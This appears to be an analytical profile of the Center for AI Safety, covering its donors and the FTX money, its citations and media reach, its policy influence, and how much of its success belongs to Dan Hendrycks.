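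By 2024 no single donor supplied half of CAIS's revenue, so CAIS depended less on Open Philanthropy, but its funding was also harder to trace. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, another large donor that year, manage accounts for individual givers, whose names usually stay private. One person's gift could appear in two rows of the table. OpenAI supplied only about 3% of revenue in 2024, but CAIS ranks OpenAI's models, so readers of those rankings would want to know about the funding.

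CAIS later hired Josué Estrada, a former chief operating officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, to run its operations and find long-term donors.

### The FTX money

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, about seven months after CAIS formed. In October 2023, the exchange's new managers told the court that they wanted information about the $6.5 million that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given CAIS. Bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some of its earlier payments and use the money to repay creditors, even if the recipient did nothing wrong.

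This was a serious threat to a new charity. FTX may have supplied nearly all of CAIS's income in 2022, its first year. CAIS's revenue that year was less than the $11.7 million combined total of the FTX money and the first Open Philanthropy grant, and Good Ventures' tax filings list that grant under 2023. CAIS had spent so little by December that it could probably have repaid most of the FTX money. Even at the end of 2024, repaying all $6.5 million would have taken more than half of its $12.6 million in assets.

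Another recipient, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, returned all its FTX money, as it announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. FTX sued two other nonprofits in May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, counted more than thirty further suits filed within a few days that November, several against nonprofits and political committees.

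The deadline for such suits was that month. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, recipients should be safe if FTX had not sued them by then and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. FTX does not appear to have sued CAIS, and neither side seems to have announced a settlement. CAIS may have kept the money or repaid some of it privately.

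### Citations, press and access

The 109 papers from the compute cluster had more than 4,000 citations by the end of 2024, or about 37 each. A few famous papers probably account for much of the total, so the average is a poor guide to a typical paper. Critics also cite the work they criticize, so the researchers who undid RMU with ten training examples added to its citation count. Citation counts also miss some of the most practical uses. For example, the Center for AI Safety reports that the American and British government AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model, before its release, which might add one citation at most.

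CAIS counted more than 50 major media engagements in 2023, not including coverage of the extinction statement, which made the front page of the New York Times. It also arranged talks at a Shanghai conference that reached more than 30,000 viewers. These figures measure the potential audience, not whether anyone acted on the message. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the statement, she gave a reply that almost any government could give without changing its policies, that the country must first mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities.

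Access to officials can bring more direct influence, but CAIS's record of it consists mostly of meetings and advisory work. Its review of 2023 lists technical advice to the British task force preparing the Bletchley summit and advice to the US State Department. It also mentions a "UK State Department", presumably a mistake for the Foreign Office. In July 2024 a Democratic senator, Brian Schatz, and a Republican congressman, French Hill, spoke at the formal launch of CAIS and the CAIS Action Fund in Washington.

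Officials who listen to CAIS do not always do what it wants. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even though, by CAIS's count, 77% of the state's voters supported the bill and more than 4,000 people called his office to ask him to sign it.

Government spending is a better measure of CAIS's influence. CAIS says it helped start a $20 million fund for AI safety research at the National Science Foundation, nearly three times what CAIS spent in 2024. The Action Fund also organized a letter in which members of Congress from both parties requested $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, and it reports that the request succeeded. Other groups wanted that money too, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

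### A founder whom researchers already knew

Hendrycks was well known in machine learning before he had an organization. Besides MMLU and MATH, he had helped create the GELU, a formula that many neural networks apply to the numbers inside each layer:

GELU(*x*) = *x* · Φ(*x*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An input of 2 becomes 1.95 and an input of −2 becomes −0.05, so the formula lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and nearly blocks large negative ones. Both BERT and GPT-3 used it, according to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*.

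The same biography mentions that an Open Philanthropy fellowship supported Hendrycks's research, so CAIS's main early donor already knew his work. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CAIS when the charity was seven months old and had hardly any record of its own. Hendrycks also told Time that his graduate research helped him get the advisory post at xAI. His reputation therefore explains the early money and contacts well, but it explains less about the public response in 2023, since few of the politicians who quoted the statement would have heard of MMLU.

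### More authors than employees

CAIS publishes much of its work with people it doesn't employ. *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper that scored GPT-5 at 57%, has 31 authors. Five of them (Hendrycks, Mazeika, Phan, Khoja and Zou) have written regularly for CAIS. Even if three of the lesser-known authors also worked there, 23, or about three-quarters, came from elsewhere. They include professors such as Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Two others, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, have helped to fund CAIS or its projects.

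An author list doesn't show who did the work. Dividing the credit equally would give CAIS's five regulars 16% of it, and would give Schmidt as much as Hendrycks, who is listed first, a place that usually goes to the person who did the most. A more useful measure is what the paper would have lost without each contributor. It probably wouldn't exist without Hendrycks and his staff, while losing Bengio and Schmidt would have left a similar paper with fewer readers.

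CAIS and Scale AI deserve credit for organizing Humanity's Last Exam, but outside contributors supplied most of its content and expertise. Offering them coauthorship cost CAIS almost nothing and gave hundreds of academics a reason to mention the exam.

Universities and companies pay most of these coauthors, so comparing CAIS's papers with its budget overstates its productivity. But persuading so many busy people to join a project takes a skill that many better-funded groups would like to have.

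### Speed, free tools and short statements

CAIS also works fast. Humanity's Last Exam came out about four months after the call for questions, though that speed probably contributed to its disputed answers. Between April 28 and June 1, 2026, CAIS published four papers, on AI wellbeing, political bias, deterrence and eigenism. The dates don't show how long each paper took, but a group that publishes this often can comment on a subject while people are still arguing about it.

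CAIS's benchmarks spread partly because they were free and needed no contract. The government institutes and CAIS's critics could all use HarmBench without asking permission. But most free benchmarks are ignored, so being free can't be the whole reason.

The extinction statement was only one sentence long, so it was even easier to adopt. A longer text would have lost some of the people who signed. More than 500 had signed when Time profiled Hendrycks in 2023, and the count later passed 700. They included Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as well as the heads of competing AI companies.

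CAIS's access to companies and officials seems to be more a result of its influence than the origin of it. Hendrycks's positions at xAI and Scale, and the advice to the British summit, all came after the statement. CAIS has since become able to hire people who already have contacts in Washington. In June 2026 it announced that Jeremy Pelter, a former acting US secretary of commerce, would be chief operating officer of its Frontier Security Institute.

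### Was it CAIS, Hendrycks or the times?

A skeptic could say that CAIS was lucky with its timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement, and governments and newspapers suddenly wanted to hear from anyone who had thought about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause had already drawn wide attention in March 2023. On this view, another group would have written a similar statement if CAIS hadn't, and CAIS's newsletter tripled its readership in 2024 because interest in AI was growing everywhere.

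Comparing CAIS with its peers would help test this theory. If other AI safety newsletters also tripled their readership that year, CAIS's growth needs no special explanation. The same comparison would work for press mentions and invitations to testify, where CAIS's share of the total matters more than its own count. MMLU is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, because leading laboratories were using it before ChatGPT existed. But MMLU also predates CAIS, so the credit goes to Hendrycks and his coauthors at Berkeley and elsewhere.

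The other doubt is that CAIS's influence is really its director's. Hendrycks is the first, last or only author of all nine papers on the front page. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the head of a laboratory is usually the last author and CAIS chose which papers to display. But he also advised the companies, wrote the textbook and spoke at DealBook, and it is hard to find a major CAIS success in which he had no part.

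Devin Kim's appointment as president is a partial test of whether CAIS has a reputation of its own. It does if Hendrycks steps back and professors still join its papers, donors still give and officials still take its calls. Continued use of existing benchmarks would be weak evidence, since people would go on using Humanity's Last Exam for a while even if CAIS closed. Wide use of a new benchmark that CAIS staff designed without Hendrycks would be stronger evidence. The Frontier Security Institute could also succeed without him, but then much of the credit might belong to Pelter and his colleagues, who had contacts in government before they joined.
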